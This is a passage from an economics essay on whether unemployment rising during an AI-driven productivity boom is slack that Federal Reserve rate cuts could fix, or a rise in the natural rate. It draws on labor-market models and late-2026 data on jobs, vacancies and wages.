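Greenspan's method partly avoids this problem because it relies on pay, prices and profits instead of measured productivity. In the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay was 4.2% higher than a year earlier, and nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output were up 18.7%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. With unemployment also low, this so far resembles 1996. But PCE inflation was 3.7% in the year to July, up from 2.9% over 2025. Li attributes about 1.2 points of the 3.7% to energy, food and other goods, so the high figure doesn't rule out a hidden productivity gain.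 It does remove Greenspan's reason for looking for one, which was that inflation stayed low while pay and profits rose.

### Forecasts of AI's contribution

Forecasts of how much AI will add to productivity growth differ by a factor of about ten. The Canadian bank BMO compared several in August 2026. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that generative AI will raise total factor productivity growth by about 0.1 points a year over the next decade, leaving output 1% higher by 2036. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.1 points a year to total factor productivity growth and 1.8 points to labor productivity growth. In early 2026 they cut the labor productivity figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. BMO notes that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic numbers, though the cut went against that interest.

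Faster progress in AI may not narrow the range of growth forecasts much. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz describe a survey that asked economists, between October 2025 and February 2026, to forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Disagreement about how capable AI would become explained very little of the variation in their forecasts of GDP growth for 2030, about a fiftieth as much as disagreement about what a given level of capability would do to the economy.

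The size of the effect also determines how soon anyone could detect it. If AI lifted trend productivity growth by 1.1 percentage points, an economist using the formula above would have raised the trend estimate by only about 0.5 points after five years. An increase of 0.1 points would be too small to distinguish from yearly swings.

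## When higher unemployment is slack and when it is not

Knowing that AI has raised trend productivity growth isn't enough to tell whether a rise in unemployment is slack. Productivity growth affects unemployment in several ways at once, and they call for different interest rates. Displaced workers may not fit the vacancies, which would raise the natural rate of unemployment. In that case, Cook would be right that cutting interest rates would mostly push up prices. Spending may also grow more slowly than productivity, so that firms can fill their orders with fewer people. Cutting interest rates would then put people back to work. And wages may take time to catch up with productivity, which would hold down inflation and lower the natural rate for a while.

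### Workers who don't fit the vacancies

Economists usually explain why unemployment and vacancies exist side by side with search-and-matching theory. Workers need time to find suitable jobs, and employers need time to find suitable workers. The unemployment rate settles where the number of people losing jobs each month equals the number finding them. If nobody enters or leaves the labor force, that level is

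unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

where s is the share of employed people who lose their jobs in a month and f is the share of unemployed people who find one. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Lose a job each month (s) | Find a job each month (f) | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.2% | 27% | 4.3% |
| More job losses | 1.4% | 27% | 4.9% |
| Slower job finding | 1.2% | 22% | 5.2% |
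| Both | 1.4% | 22% | 6.0% |

AI could raise s through layoffs of programmers, and lower f if those programmers have to retrain before anyone will hire them. As in the earlier example of programmers and nurses, inflation then wouldn't ease much, and a rate cut would mostly raise pay in occupations that are already short of staff.

The job-finding rate also falls in an ordinary recession, when firms have fewer orders and advertise fewer jobs, but stronger demand raises it again. The natural rate rises only if people would lose jobs more often, or find them more slowly, even with adequate demand.

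Growth can have this effect on its own. *Growth and Unemployment* (Aghion and Howitt, 1994) models an economy in which firms have to move workers to new jobs before they can use new technologies. It describes a creative-destruction effect in which faster growth makes existing jobs obsolete sooner, so more people become unemployed. Faster growth also discourages firms from advertising new jobs, because those won't last as long either.

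How quickly a job becomes obsolete depends on whether it can use the new technology. Pissarides and Vallanti (2004), in *Productivity Growth and Employment*, give the example of an office worker who gets a new version of Windows, learns to use it and keeps the job. In their model, what workers could earn elsewhere rises as fast as technology improves. If a job can't use the technology, the firm closes it once it produces less than the pay needed to keep someone in it. Suppose a new job initially produces 12% more than that minimum. If technology improves by 2% a year and the job can use none of it, the margin disappears in a little under six years. At 4% a year, it disappears in under three. If the job can use half of each improvement, it lasts twice as long. How long programming jobs last therefore depends heavily on whether companies give their programmers AI tools or hand the work to AI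 and hire different people.

### Spending that lags behind productivity

Suppose 100 workers at a furniture factory make 1,000 chairs a week, and then become 5% more productive. The factory can keep all of them busy only if it sells 1,050 chairs. It might sell that many by cutting prices, but firms often leave prices alone for months, and customers whose incomes haven't changed have little reason to buy more chairs at the old price. The factory now needs only about 95 workers, so it lets five go. They know how to make chairs, and the factory would take them back if orders rose by 5%, so their unemployment is slack. Inflation falls too, because each chair costs less to make. A rate cut would help with both of the Fed's goals.

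Several studies have found that better technology reduces work at first. In *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, Galí (1999) separated the effects of technology from those of demand by assuming that only technology can change labor productivity permanently. Hours worked fell after technology improved, and the decline persisted. Most of the findings held in most G7 countries.

*Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?* (Basu, Fernald and Kimball, 2004) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Output per hour can rise because a busy firm works its staff harder, so the paper used changes in the length of the workweek to estimate how hard people and machines were working, and removed that effect from postwar US industry data. After a 1% improvement in technology, output hardly changed in the first year and hours fell sharply. Hours recovered over the next two years,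 and output ended up about 1.5% higher. Prices fell by about 0.5% at first and by about 1% in total.

Hours and prices would both fall if spending had not kept up with productivity. Basu and colleagues preferred that explanation, but they also listed others. Two of these, the movement of workers between industries and the time it takes to learn a new technology, are closer to Cook's explanation. The best evidence for weak spending comes from Marchetti and Nucci's study of Italian firms, which Basu and colleagues cite. In that study, better technology reduced the use of labor and other inputs only at firms that were slow to change their prices.

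Barnichon (2010), in *Productivity and unemployment over the business cycle*, studied unemployment using US data from 1948 to 2008. When better technology raised productivity by 0.5%, unemployment rose by about 0.2 percentage points, with the increase peaking after about two quarters and then fading. The increase was smaller after 1984, which fits the view that the Fed had become more willing to respond with easier policy. Basu and colleagues also note that better technology reduces work only if the central bank doesn't offset the effect. They expect central banks to respond late because recognizing the improvement takes so long.

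Other economists dispute the direction of the effect. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Vigfusson, in *The Response of Hours to a Technology Shock*, used an earlier version of Basu and colleagues' technology measure and concluded that hours rise when technology improves. Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers use the level of hours per person or its growth rate. Both hours per person and technology growth were higher before 1973 than afterward, and that coincidence can show up in a statistical model as an effect of technology on hours. When Fernald allowed for these breaks in trend, in *Trend Breaks, Long-Run Restrictions, and the Contractionary Effects of Technology Improvements*, hours fell sharply with either measure.

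Fernald was defending joint work with Basu and Kimball. But Karl Whelan also found that Galí's result held up under changes to the data definitions and model details, while the opposing result did not. On balance, the evidence favors a temporary fall in hours.

The effect of new technology on hours and output also depends on what it helps produce. In *Sector-Specific Technical Change*, Basu, Fernald and colleagues (2013) found that better ways of making investment goods sharply reduced both, while better ways of making consumer goods generally increased activity. Official statistics count software as investment, so AI that writes software improves the production of an investment good.

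Hours can also fall without creating slack. In simulations that Williams presented in May, people who realized at once that a productivity boom had begun expected to be richer, so they consumed more and chose to work less. When they recognized the boom gradually, as people have in the past, the initial fall in hours was much smaller. People who choose to work less aren't looking for jobs, so their choice would shorten hours or lower participation more than it would raise unemployment.

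Two models from 2026 apply the demand argument to AI, and in both a rate cut has a drawback. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, distinguish augmentation, in which AI makes workers more productive at their existing tasks, from automation, in which machines take over some of the tasks. Both reduce the demand for labor in the short run. Employers in the model can't cut wages in dollar terms, so unemployment rises unless the central bank supports spending. But lower interest rates stimulate the other sector as well as the one that has adopted AI, so the central bank has to accept some inflation to reduce unemployment.

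*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) considers a shortage of spending that could last longer. Automation raises potential output but reduces workers' share of income, and workers spend most of what they earn. Suppose AI moves $100 from wages to profits, and workers spend 90 cents of each dollar while shareholders spend 50. Spending falls by $40 just as the economy becomes able to produce more. Fornaro and Wolf find that lower interest rates can turn the resulting slump into a boom, but that AI also worsens the short-run trade-off between inflation and employment.

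Cook allowed for something similar in her February remarks, when she said the neutral rate could fall if the transition gave well-off consumers a larger share of income. The Fed would then need lower interest rates just to keep demand adequate, so the displacement that worries her could also be a reason to cut rates.

### Wages that lag behind productivity

The economists Laurence Ball and Robert Moffitt argued in 2001 that workers judge whether a raise is fair partly by their past raises, so pay growth doesn't pick up immediately when productivity growth does.

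Suppose workers expect raises of 3.5% a year and productivity grows by 1.5%. Labor costs per unit of output then rise by about 2%, in line with the Fed's inflation target. If productivity growth increases to 3% while raises stay at 3.5%, those costs rise by only 0.5%. Employers could give raises of up to 5% without labor costs per unit growing faster than 2%. If each one-point drop in unemployment added one point to pay growth, the natural rate of unemployment would fall by 1.5 points, from 4.2% to 2.7%. As workers got used to larger raises and began to expect 5%, the natural rate would return to 4.2%.

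During those years, unemployment of 5% would include much more slack than usual, and the Fed could cut rates without pushing inflation above its target. This is one explanation for the low unemployment and low inflation of the late 1990s.

Faster productivity growth may hold down inflation less this time, because many people already expect a boom from AI. In simulations that Williams presented, it held down inflation for a sustained period when people were slow to notice it, but lowered inflation by less than a tenth of a percentage point when they noticed immediately. Still, labor costs don't seem to be pushing inflation up. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 4.2% and productivity rose 2.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so labor costs per unit of output rose by about 1.8%. That would be compatible with 2% inflation if other costs and profit margins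 were stable.

### Growth that makes hiring more worthwhile

Aghion and Howitt also described an effect that lowers the natural rate for longer. A firm pays to recruit someone today and earns the profit from the job over the following years. If growth makes that profit rise faster, the job is worth more now, and firms advertise more jobs. Economists call this the capitalization effect. For a job that can keep using new technology,

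value of a job = yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + yearly chance that the job ends − growth of profit)

Suppose a job earns the firm $5,000 in profit a year, the interest rate is 4%, and the job has a 10% chance of ending each year. If the profit grows by 2% a year, the job is worth about $41,700 to the firm. If it grows by 3%, the job is worth about $45,500, or 9% more. But if the interest rate also rose by one percentage point, the gain would disappear. Faster productivity growth tends to raise interest rates in the long run, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether firms will hire more.

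Pissarides and Vallanti used data from fifteen industrial countries between 1965 and 1995 to estimate the overall effect of total factor productivity growth on employment. Faster productivity growth reduced employment in the first year, probably because firms cut jobs more quickly than they create them. It then increased employment for several years.

They simulated the productivity slowdown of the 1970s, when annual growth in US total factor productivity fell from 1.9% in 1960–73 to 0.8% in 1974–92. They estimated that this was enough to raise unemployment from 5.0% to 6.6%, close to the actual average of 6.8%. At that ratio, one extra point of growth would eventually lower unemployment by about 1.5 points. Half of the change in unemployment took five or six years. The simulation explained less of the rise in European unemployment.

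These results fit only if existing jobs could use at least 96% of new technology. At 96%, the job that lasted just under six years in the earlier example would take about 140 years to become obsolete. In the published version, *The impact of TFP growth on steady-state unemployment* (2007), Pissarides and Vallanti concluded that creative destruction played no role in long-run unemployment.

These estimates are strong evidence against the view that faster productivity growth normally raises the natural rate. But they describe whole economies before 1996, and Pissarides and Vallanti accept that creative destruction can be substantial in particular industries. Their model also explained at most half of the estimated effect. AI might replace jobs that earlier technologies improved.

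Some of the causation may run from employment to productivity. In his Barron's article *Thank Full Employment, Not AI, for Rising Productivity*, the economist J. W. Mason argues that recent productivity gains are what one would expect from a strong labor market. When workers are scarce and expensive, firms have more reason to find ways to use fewer of them. Mason wasn't replying to Cook, but if he is right, letting unemployment rise could weaken the productivity growth she assumed would continue.

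### Adding the effects together

Suppose unemployment rises from 4.3% to 5.8% during a productivity boom, and the natural rate starts at 4.2%. Slow wage growth and a stronger incentive to hire together lower the natural rate by 0.6 points, while poor matches between workers and vacancies raise it by an unknown amount.

| Effect of poor matches on the natural rate | New natural rate | Slack when unemployment is 5.8% |
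|---|---|---|
| +0.4 points | 4.0% | 1.8 points |
| +1.0 points | 4.6% | 1.2 points |
| +2.0 points | 5.6% | 0.2 points |

Cook's warning applies in the last row, where slack has barely increased from its starting level of 0.1 points. In the other two rows, most of the rise in unemployment is slack and a rate cut would help. Productivity growth could be the same in all three. For Cook to be right, the mismatch between workers and vacancies has to outweigh the effects that lower the natural rate, and it has to account for nearly all of the rise in unemployment. A productivity boom doesn't guarantee that, and in past data faster growth usually went with lower unemployment after the first year or two.

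One reason for Cook to expect something different from AI is that investment is already adding to demand, so firms may not be short of orders. By June she was pointing to signs that AI investment was raising prices for chips, high-tech equipment, software and construction labor, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). Axios also cited a World Economic Forum survey in which economists expected most sectors to wait another two years for notable productivity gains. If the spending comes before the gains, demand will rise faster than the capacity to meet it in the first part of the boom, and the furniture factory is a poor model for that period.

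AI may also displace people in only a few occupations. Builders, cooks and accountants may all lose their jobs in a recession, but a general recovery in spending will bring back many of the same jobs. If AI takes over coding, programmers may all be looking for the same kind of work while employers are hiring for other kinds.

Concentration in a few occupations also limits how much displacement can raise national unemployment. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so an extra 500,000 unemployed programmers and other office workers would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate. A two-point rise, as in the table's last row, would require about 3.4 million more unemployed people. For that to happen, displacement would have to reach many occupations, or displaced workers would have to stay unemployed for a long time.

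Inflation could help show who is right, since it should fall if the higher unemployment is slack, but AI may complicate this test by changing how firms set prices. Lenzu (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Monetary Policy* that AI can change how inflation responds to shifts in supply and demand even when the usual measures of slack stay the same. For example, if shops used AI to adjust prices more often, inflation might fall faster for a given amount of slack.

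### Whether lower interest rates help workers change jobs

Even if Cook is right that the unemployed don't fit the vacancies, that doesn't mean the Fed should avoid a rate cut. In *Monetary Policy in Times of Structural Reallocation*, a 2021 paper for the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole conference, Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues showed that easier policy can be the best response even when workers are in the wrong industry.

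Their model has two industries, and customers' tastes shift from one to the other. Employers can raise wages but not cut them. Suppose each industry has 50 workers, each worker makes one unit a year, and every unit sells for $1. Customers used to divide their spending equally, but now they spend 48% on the shrinking industry and 52% on the growing one. At first, workers can't move between industries.

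| Total spending | Out of work in the shrinking industry | Price increase in the growing industry | Price increase overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $96.20 | 3.8 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| $100.00 | 2 of 50 | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| $104.20 | 0 of 50 | 8.3% | 4.2% |

With total spending of $100, customers spend $48 on the shrinking industry, which is enough to employ only 48 people. The growing industry gets $52 but can make only 50 units, so it raises prices. The central bank can prevent any inflation by reducing total spending to $96.20, but then nearly twice as many people are out of work. It can restore full employment by raising spending to $104.20, but that causes more inflation.

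Cook described this trade-off, but a rate cut still reduces unemployment. It raises prices in the growing industry, so some customers return to the shrinking one, which can then employ more people. Guerrieri and colleagues find that the best policy always accepts some inflation, because a small amount does little harm while each extra person in work is a clear gain.

When workers can switch industries at a cost, a rate cut affects their decision in two ways. It improves their chances of finding work in their old industry, which gives them less reason to leave, but it also raises pay in the growing industry, which gives them more reason to go there. In the main version of the model, the pay effect is stronger, so a rate cut speeds up the move. If wages can't rise, only the first effect remains. A rate cut then slows the move, and the central bank should be more cautious about cutting.

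Workers who change industries also help others by leaving more openings for those who stay behind and easing the shortage in the industry they join. But workers don't take those benefits into account when deciding whether to move, so too few do. A subsidy for moving would let the central bank achieve both lower unemployment and lower inflation, which supports Cook's view that education and workforce policies are better suited to the problem.

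In the two-industry example, the shrinking industry rehires people when its customers return. But if AI writes software, companies may respond to higher spending on software by buying more computing power instead of rehiring programmers. A rate cut could still raise pay in growing occupations such as nursing, but programmers couldn't become nurses within a few months because they would have to train first. The argument for a cut is stronger if displaced workers can move into jobs that use many of their existing skills.

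There is some reason to doubt that workers' need to change industries would cause much unemployment in a strong economy. Guerrieri and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and Johannes Wieland, who found that shifts of jobs between industries raised unemployment in recessions but had no apparent effect in expansions. Cook's scenario has strong growth, so this evidence suggests people would find new work fairly easily. But AI might displace people faster than those earlier shifts did, or reduce hiring in many industries at once.

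### How slack can become structural unemployment

Unemployment that starts as slack may become part of the natural rate. People who are out of work for a long time can lose skills and contacts, and some employers avoid applicants with long gaps in their work history. These people find jobs more slowly even after demand recovers. In the first table of this section, a fall in the monthly job-finding rate from 27% to 22% raised unemployment from 4.3% to 5.2%. If long spells without work caused that fall, an earlier shortage of spending would have raised the natural rate by 0.9 percentage points, even if AI had displaced nobody.

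Pissarides and Vallanti found indirect evidence for part of this argument. Unemployment restrained wages less in countries where people could draw unemployment benefits for longer. They considered this consistent with the view that long-lasting benefits lead to long spells of unemployment, and that the long-term unemployed put less downward pressure on wages. Their estimates don't show how much of the effect comes from lost skills, or how long weak demand would have to last to cause it. Economists argued over the same question after the 2008 financial crisis.

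If the effect is large, waiting for proof that unemployment is slack could turn some of it into structural unemployment. Reuters' commentary *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world*, which wasn't a direct answer to Cook, called the market's fear of AI overdone but saw a real risk that governments and central banks would respond too slowly to short-term disruption. A quick rate cut would most help people whose old jobs could return when spending recovers. Programmers whose work AI has taken over could also lose skills and contacts while unemployed, but they would probably need retraining before more spending could help them much.

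## How to check the unemployment rate against other labor data

Weak demand and a poor fit between workers and vacancies can raise the unemployment rate by the same amount, but they affect other labor data differently. Employers advertise fewer jobs and offer smaller raises when demand is weak, but they keep advertising and compete for the few suitable candidates when workers don't fit the vacancies.

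### What each figure should show

Most of the relevant US figures come out every month. In the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, employers report how many vacancies they have and how many people they hired, lost or laid off. The Labor Department counts new claims for unemployment benefits every week. The table shows what to expect from each figure if unemployment has risen.

| Figure | If most of the rise is slack | If the natural rate has risen |
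|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Fall in most industries | Hold steady or rise outside the shrinking occupations |
| Quits | Fall, because few people expect to find a better job | Fall in shrinking occupations but hold up elsewhere |
| Hires | Fall along with vacancies | Fall relative to vacancies, because jobs take longer to fill |
| Layoffs and new benefit claims | Jump in many industries, then drop back | Rise mainly in the affected occupations, and may stay higher |
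| Length of unemployment | Rises for most groups and falls when demand recovers | Rises most for displaced workers and stays high despite plentiful vacancies |
| Wage growth | Slows in most occupations | Holds steady or picks up, with the largest raises where staff are scarce |
| Unit labor costs | Grow more slowly once firms have cut surplus staff | Grow as fast as before, or faster |
| Labor force participation | Falls a little, then recovers with demand | Falls for longer if displaced workers give up looking |
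| Labor's share of income | Often rises at first, because profits fall faster than pay | Has no clear direction, but falls if AI shifts income from pay to profits |

Vacancies and wage growth are the most useful measures for telling the two cases apart, because each should move in a different direction depending on the case. Layoffs may rise and participation may fall in both cases, so interpreting them requires a breakdown by occupation or several years of data. Unit labor costs are less useful during a productivity boom, because the boom holds them down whether or not there is slack.

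Labor's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers, is better evidence about AI than about slack. In the survey that Money and Banking describes, economists forecast nearly the same unemployment rate whether AI progress was slow or rapid, but they expected labor's share to be several points lower by 2030 if progress was rapid.

### The Beveridge curve

The Beveridge curve plots the vacancy rate against the unemployment rate. It slopes downward because employers advertise many jobs in good times, when unemployment is low, and few in bad times. When demand weakens, the economy moves along the curve toward fewer vacancies and higher unemployment. When employers and job seekers match less efficiently, the curve shifts outward, so unemployment is higher at any given vacancy rate. Anderson and Lubik (2026) explain in *The Natural Beveridge Curve* that monetary policy can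 move the economy along the curve but is unlikely to reverse a structural shift in it.

In the earlier example, unemployment rose from 4.3% to 5.2% when the monthly job-finding rate fell from 27% to 22%. Economists usually assume that this rate depends on how many vacancies there are for each unemployed person:

job-finding rate = matching efficiency × (vacancies ÷ unemployed people)^0.4

Matching efficiency measures how easily workers and employers find each other for a given number of vacancies per unemployed person. The exponent of 0.4 is within the usual range of estimates. The table assumes that the vacancy rate also starts at 4.3%.

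| | Vacancy rate | Unemployment rate | Vacancies per unemployed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.3% | 4.3% | 1.0 |
| Demand weakens | 3.1% | 5.2% | 0.6 |
| Matching efficiency falls by an eighth | 4.3% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Monthly job losses rise from 1.2% to 1.4% of workers | 4.3% | 5.4% | 0.8 |

Weaker demand and poorer matching both raise unemployment to 5.2%, but vacancies fall only if demand is weaker. In the last row, extra job losses raise unemployment without changing vacancies, which looks like poorer matching even though matching efficiency is the same. Layoffs often surge at the start of a recession, so an outward shift of the curve at that point may reflect slack rather than poorer matching.

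The working paper *Dynamic Beveridge Curve Accounting* finds that changes in job losses, changes in matching efficiency and the time unemployment takes to adjust all helped shift the curve during and after the 2007–09 recession. When demand recovers, for example, employers advertise jobs before they fill them, so vacancies can rise while unemployment is still high.

An increase in the number of workers can also shift the curve. *The U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a Chicago Fed article, explains that unemployment rises for a while when more people than expected start looking for work. Hiring then becomes cheaper, so firms advertise more jobs, and unemployment and vacancies rise together.

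A given vacancy rate may mean different things at different times. Anderson and Lubik estimate that the normal vacancy rate began rising around 2010, and they suggest that online recruiting may be part of the reason because it makes posting a job easier. A high vacancy rate today therefore doesn't necessarily indicate as severe a staff shortage as the same rate would have in 2005.

Whether the curve has shifted also depends on the period compared. The Richmond Fed found that vacancies and unemployment in early 2026 fit their pre-pandemic relationship. But Poleg calculates in *The Beveridge curve remains outward-shifted* that the vacancy rate since 2023 has averaged about 0.4 percentage points higher than the 2010s pattern would imply. Both could be right, because Poleg's average includes 2023, when vacancies were still unusually high after the pandemic.

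### Tracking people in and out of work

Barnichon and Figura (2010), in *What Drives Movements in the Unemployment Rate*, dealt with some of these problems by using the household survey to estimate how many people moved each month between having a job, looking for one and doing neither. They used past data to calculate how quickly unemployed people normally find work at a given number of vacancies per unemployed person. They attributed any shortfall from that pace to poorer matching.

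They also separated people who had been laid off from those who had quit or just started looking for work. They counted changes in vacancies and layoffs as labor demand, and counted quits, movements in and out of the labor force, and demographic changes as labor supply. A wave of layoffs in a recession would therefore count as weak demand, although it shifts the Beveridge curve outward.

Between 1976 and 2009, changes in labor demand accounted for about three-quarters of the swings in unemployment over the business cycle. Changes in labor supply explained almost all of the long-run trend, mostly because baby boomers aged and women became more likely to stay in the labor force. Poorer matching of workers to jobs usually had little effect, but it added about 1.5 percentage points to unemployment in 2009.

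AI could make this method misleading. A company that replaces its programmers with AI lays them off and stops advertising programming jobs. Barnichon and Figura's method would count both changes as weaker labor demand, but a rate cut might not bring the jobs back. Only the programmers' difficulty in finding other work would count as poor matching. So a fall in labor demand, as measured by this method, doesn't show whether more spending would reverse it.

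Poorer matching can be a result of high unemployment rather than its original cause. Anderson and Lubik note that the Beveridge curve has tended to shift during and after long, deep recessions. Their estimate of the natural rate of unemployment rose by one percentage point after 2007, which fits the earlier point that slack can become structural if it lasts.

Using the same kind of data, the San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) finds that the share of unemployed people who found a job each month fell from 30% in January 2023 to 25% in January 2026. The drop in vacancies per unemployed person can account for this decline without poorer matching. According to the Richmond Fed, the vacancy rate fell from 6.2% to 4.2% over those three years, while unemployment rose from about 3.4% to 4.3%. Under the formula above, those changes alone would have cut the job-finding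 rate to about 23%.

The pattern across groups is harder to explain by weak demand alone. The job-finding rate fell by 30% for unemployed college graduates, who normally find work quickly, but rose for people who hadn't finished high school. From 2006 to 2009, by contrast, the rate fell at every level of education. The San Francisco Fed concludes that the recent slowdown may be structural, and its list of possible causes includes job cuts at technology companies and government contractors, and early effects of AI. It also says the slowdown could be an early sign of a weaker labor market.

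### The Sahm rule

Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, devised a rule for detecting recessions early. It subtracts the lowest three-month average unemployment rate of the previous year from the average over the latest three months. A difference of at least half a percentage point signals a recession. The rule works because unemployment usually climbs quickly once it starts rising. People who lose their jobs spend less, so other firms lose sales and lay off more people.

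In July 2024 the rule signaled a recession that didn't happen. Unemployment had averaged 4.13% over three months, 0.53 points above its low of 3.6%. But much of the increase came from people joining the labor force. Immigration was high, and newcomers count as unemployed while they look for their first job. Employers had slowed their hiring but were still adding jobs, and layoffs stayed low, so the usual spiral of job losses and falling spending didn't begin. Sahm warned at the time that changes in labor supply were probably making the labor market look weaker than it was.

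The rule again came close to triggering in 2025. Unemployment rose from 4.0% in January to 4.6% in November (Gould, 2025, *Federal layoffs trigger a sharp slowdown in job growth*), but the three-month average rose by only about 0.4 percentage points because it smooths out single months. The government published no unemployment rate for October. Unemployment fell after November.

The rule could miss a slow rise in unemployment. If AI raised unemployment steadily by 0.4 points a year, the rate would go from 4.3% to 6.3% in five years without triggering a signal. A sudden wave of displacement could trigger one even if spending was strong. The rule measures how fast unemployment is rising, so a policymaker still needs data on vacancies and wages to judge the cause.

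### How many new jobs the economy needs

Changes in the labor force also affect how to interpret job growth. The number of new jobs needed each month to keep the unemployment rate steady, often called the breakeven rate, is roughly

jobs needed = growth of the labor force × (1 − unemployment rate)

About 275 million people in the United States are old enough to count in the labor statistics, and roughly 62% of them are in the labor force. Suppose that population grows by 200,000 a month, while aging lowers the participation rate by 0.2 percentage points a year. Population growth adds about 124,000 people to the labor force each month, and aging removes about 46,000. To keep unemployment at 4%, employers then have to add about 75,000 jobs a month. If lower immigration cuts population growth to 75,000 a month, the two effects cancel out, and unemployment can stay at 4% without any job growth.

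This is close to what has happened. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Welcome to the new zero*, cites a Dallas Fed estimate that the breakeven rate peaked at about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023 and averaged −3,000 from August to December 2025. The Dallas Fed attributed the drop to lower immigration and estimated that, in the second half of 2025, about 55,000 more unauthorized immigrants left the country each month than arrived. Other estimates of the breakeven rate are higher. For 2026, Bank of America puts it at about 20,000 and the consultancy Oxford Economics at about 50,000. Oxford Economics expects it to reach zero in 2027.

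By the Dallas Fed's estimates, adding 100,000 jobs a month would have raised the unemployment rate by about one percentage point over a year in 2023, but lowered it at an annual pace of about 0.7 points in late 2025. Weak job growth was therefore stronger evidence of slack in 2023 than it is now.

### The November 2026 jobs report

The jobs report for November 2026, released on December 4, shows why it matters to check the unemployment rate against other data. The rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, the lowest since January 2025, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its job growth figures for September, from 60,000 to 3,000, and October, from 165,000 to 144,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*).

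The job count comes from a survey of employers, and the unemployment rate from a survey of households. In the household survey, employment rose by 22,000 and the labor force shrank by 178,000. The number of unemployed people therefore fell by 200,000, to 6.9 million, the figure in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). If those 178,000 people had been looking for work, the unemployment rate would have stayed at about 4.1%.

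The 178,000 figure is the difference between much larger numbers of people entering and leaving the labor force, so it doesn't mean that 178,000 unemployed people gave up looking for work. Some of those who left may have retired from jobs that unemployed people then took. All of these changes are also small compared with the surveys' margins of error. The margin for the monthly change in the employer survey is more than 100,000 jobs, so the reported loss of 6,000 could have been a moderate gain.

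Averaging several months reduces the noise. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research said monthly job growth had averaged 47,000 over three months. He said most estimates imply that this is enough to keep unemployment from rising with net immigration near zero. That pace is more than twice Bank of America's breakeven estimate and just below Oxford's. The Sahm rule was not triggered either, because unemployment averaged 4.1% from September to November, lower than a year before.

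Economists found the report hard to reconcile with other data, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). Rainey collected some of their conflicting interpretations. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that employers couldn't add many jobs because nearly everyone who wanted work already had it. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and said the country was stuck with little hiring or firing. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan thought the labor market was still healthy. Andrew Husby of BNP Paribas described a new normal in which job growth is slow and productivity provides more of the economy's growth.

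Slow wage growth is the main problem for Weinberg's interpretation. If employers were competing for a shrinking pool of workers, they should have offered larger raises. But average hourly earnings rose only 3.0% over the year, the slowest growth since May 2021. Inflation was near 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought about 0.7% less than it had a year earlier.

Husby's explanation fits the productivity figures through September, but November's job losses add little support for it. A month with fewer jobs could reflect higher productivity, lower demand, fewer available workers or sampling error, and the jobs report does not measure output.

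### Vacancies, claims and wages in late 2026

Job vacancies don't fit a sharp drop in demand for workers. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that the vacancy rate rose from 4.0% in December 2025 to 4.6% in October, the highest since May 2024. Unemployment fell from 4.4% to 4.1% over the same period. The economy therefore moved up along the Beveridge curve, as it does when demand for workers strengthens.

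This contradicted expectations from early in the year. The Richmond Fed had warned that unemployment could rise if vacancies kept falling, and the Chicago Fed article forecast unemployment of around 4.5% and a vacancy rate just under 4%. There were 7.7 million vacancies in October, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026), or about 1.1 per unemployed person. KPMG (2026) put the ratio at 1.0 in May. Anderson and Lubik estimated a natural unemployment rate of 4.3% and a normal vacancy rate of 4.0% for the end of 2025. By those estimates, the labor market was somewhat tighter than normal.

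From September to October, vacancies rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Together, these increases exceeded the national increase of 214,000. Both sectors include many AI-exposed occupations, so employers were still looking for people in those fields. But one month of vacancy data doesn't show how many people they will hire or which jobs they want to fill.

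Layoffs were also very low. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the fewest since May 1969, when the labor force was less than half its present size. Thanksgiving makes that week's number unreliable, one economist told ABC News (*US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969*, 2026), but the four-week average was still only 194,000, and no week in 2026 had been above 230,000. Employers laid off about 1% of their workers in October, close to a record low.

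Some figures were weaker. The share of workers who quit their jobs slipped to 2.1% in October, so people may have become less confident about finding a better job. The hiring rate stayed at 3.4% even though vacancies rose. Employers may have needed more time to fill the new openings, or applicants may have been a poor fit for them.

People who were already unemployed had more trouble finding work than the low unemployment rate suggests. About 1.9 million people, or 28% of the unemployed, had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. That share is high partly because few people have recently lost their jobs, so fewer short spells of unemployment bring it down. The long-term unemployed were only about 1.1% of the labor force. Times of Oman's *US initial jobless claims decline by 10,000 to 181,000; continuing claims rise* (2026) reported that the number of people still drawing benefits also rose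 in the latest data. This increase is consistent with slow hiring.

How much wage growth has slowed depends on the measure of pay. The earlier estimate that labor costs per unit of output rose by about 1.8% used a broad measure of hourly pay that includes benefits and bonuses. Using the 3.0% growth in average hourly earnings instead would give an increase of only about 0.6%. The investment firm PIMCO also concludes that the labor market isn't a source of inflation.

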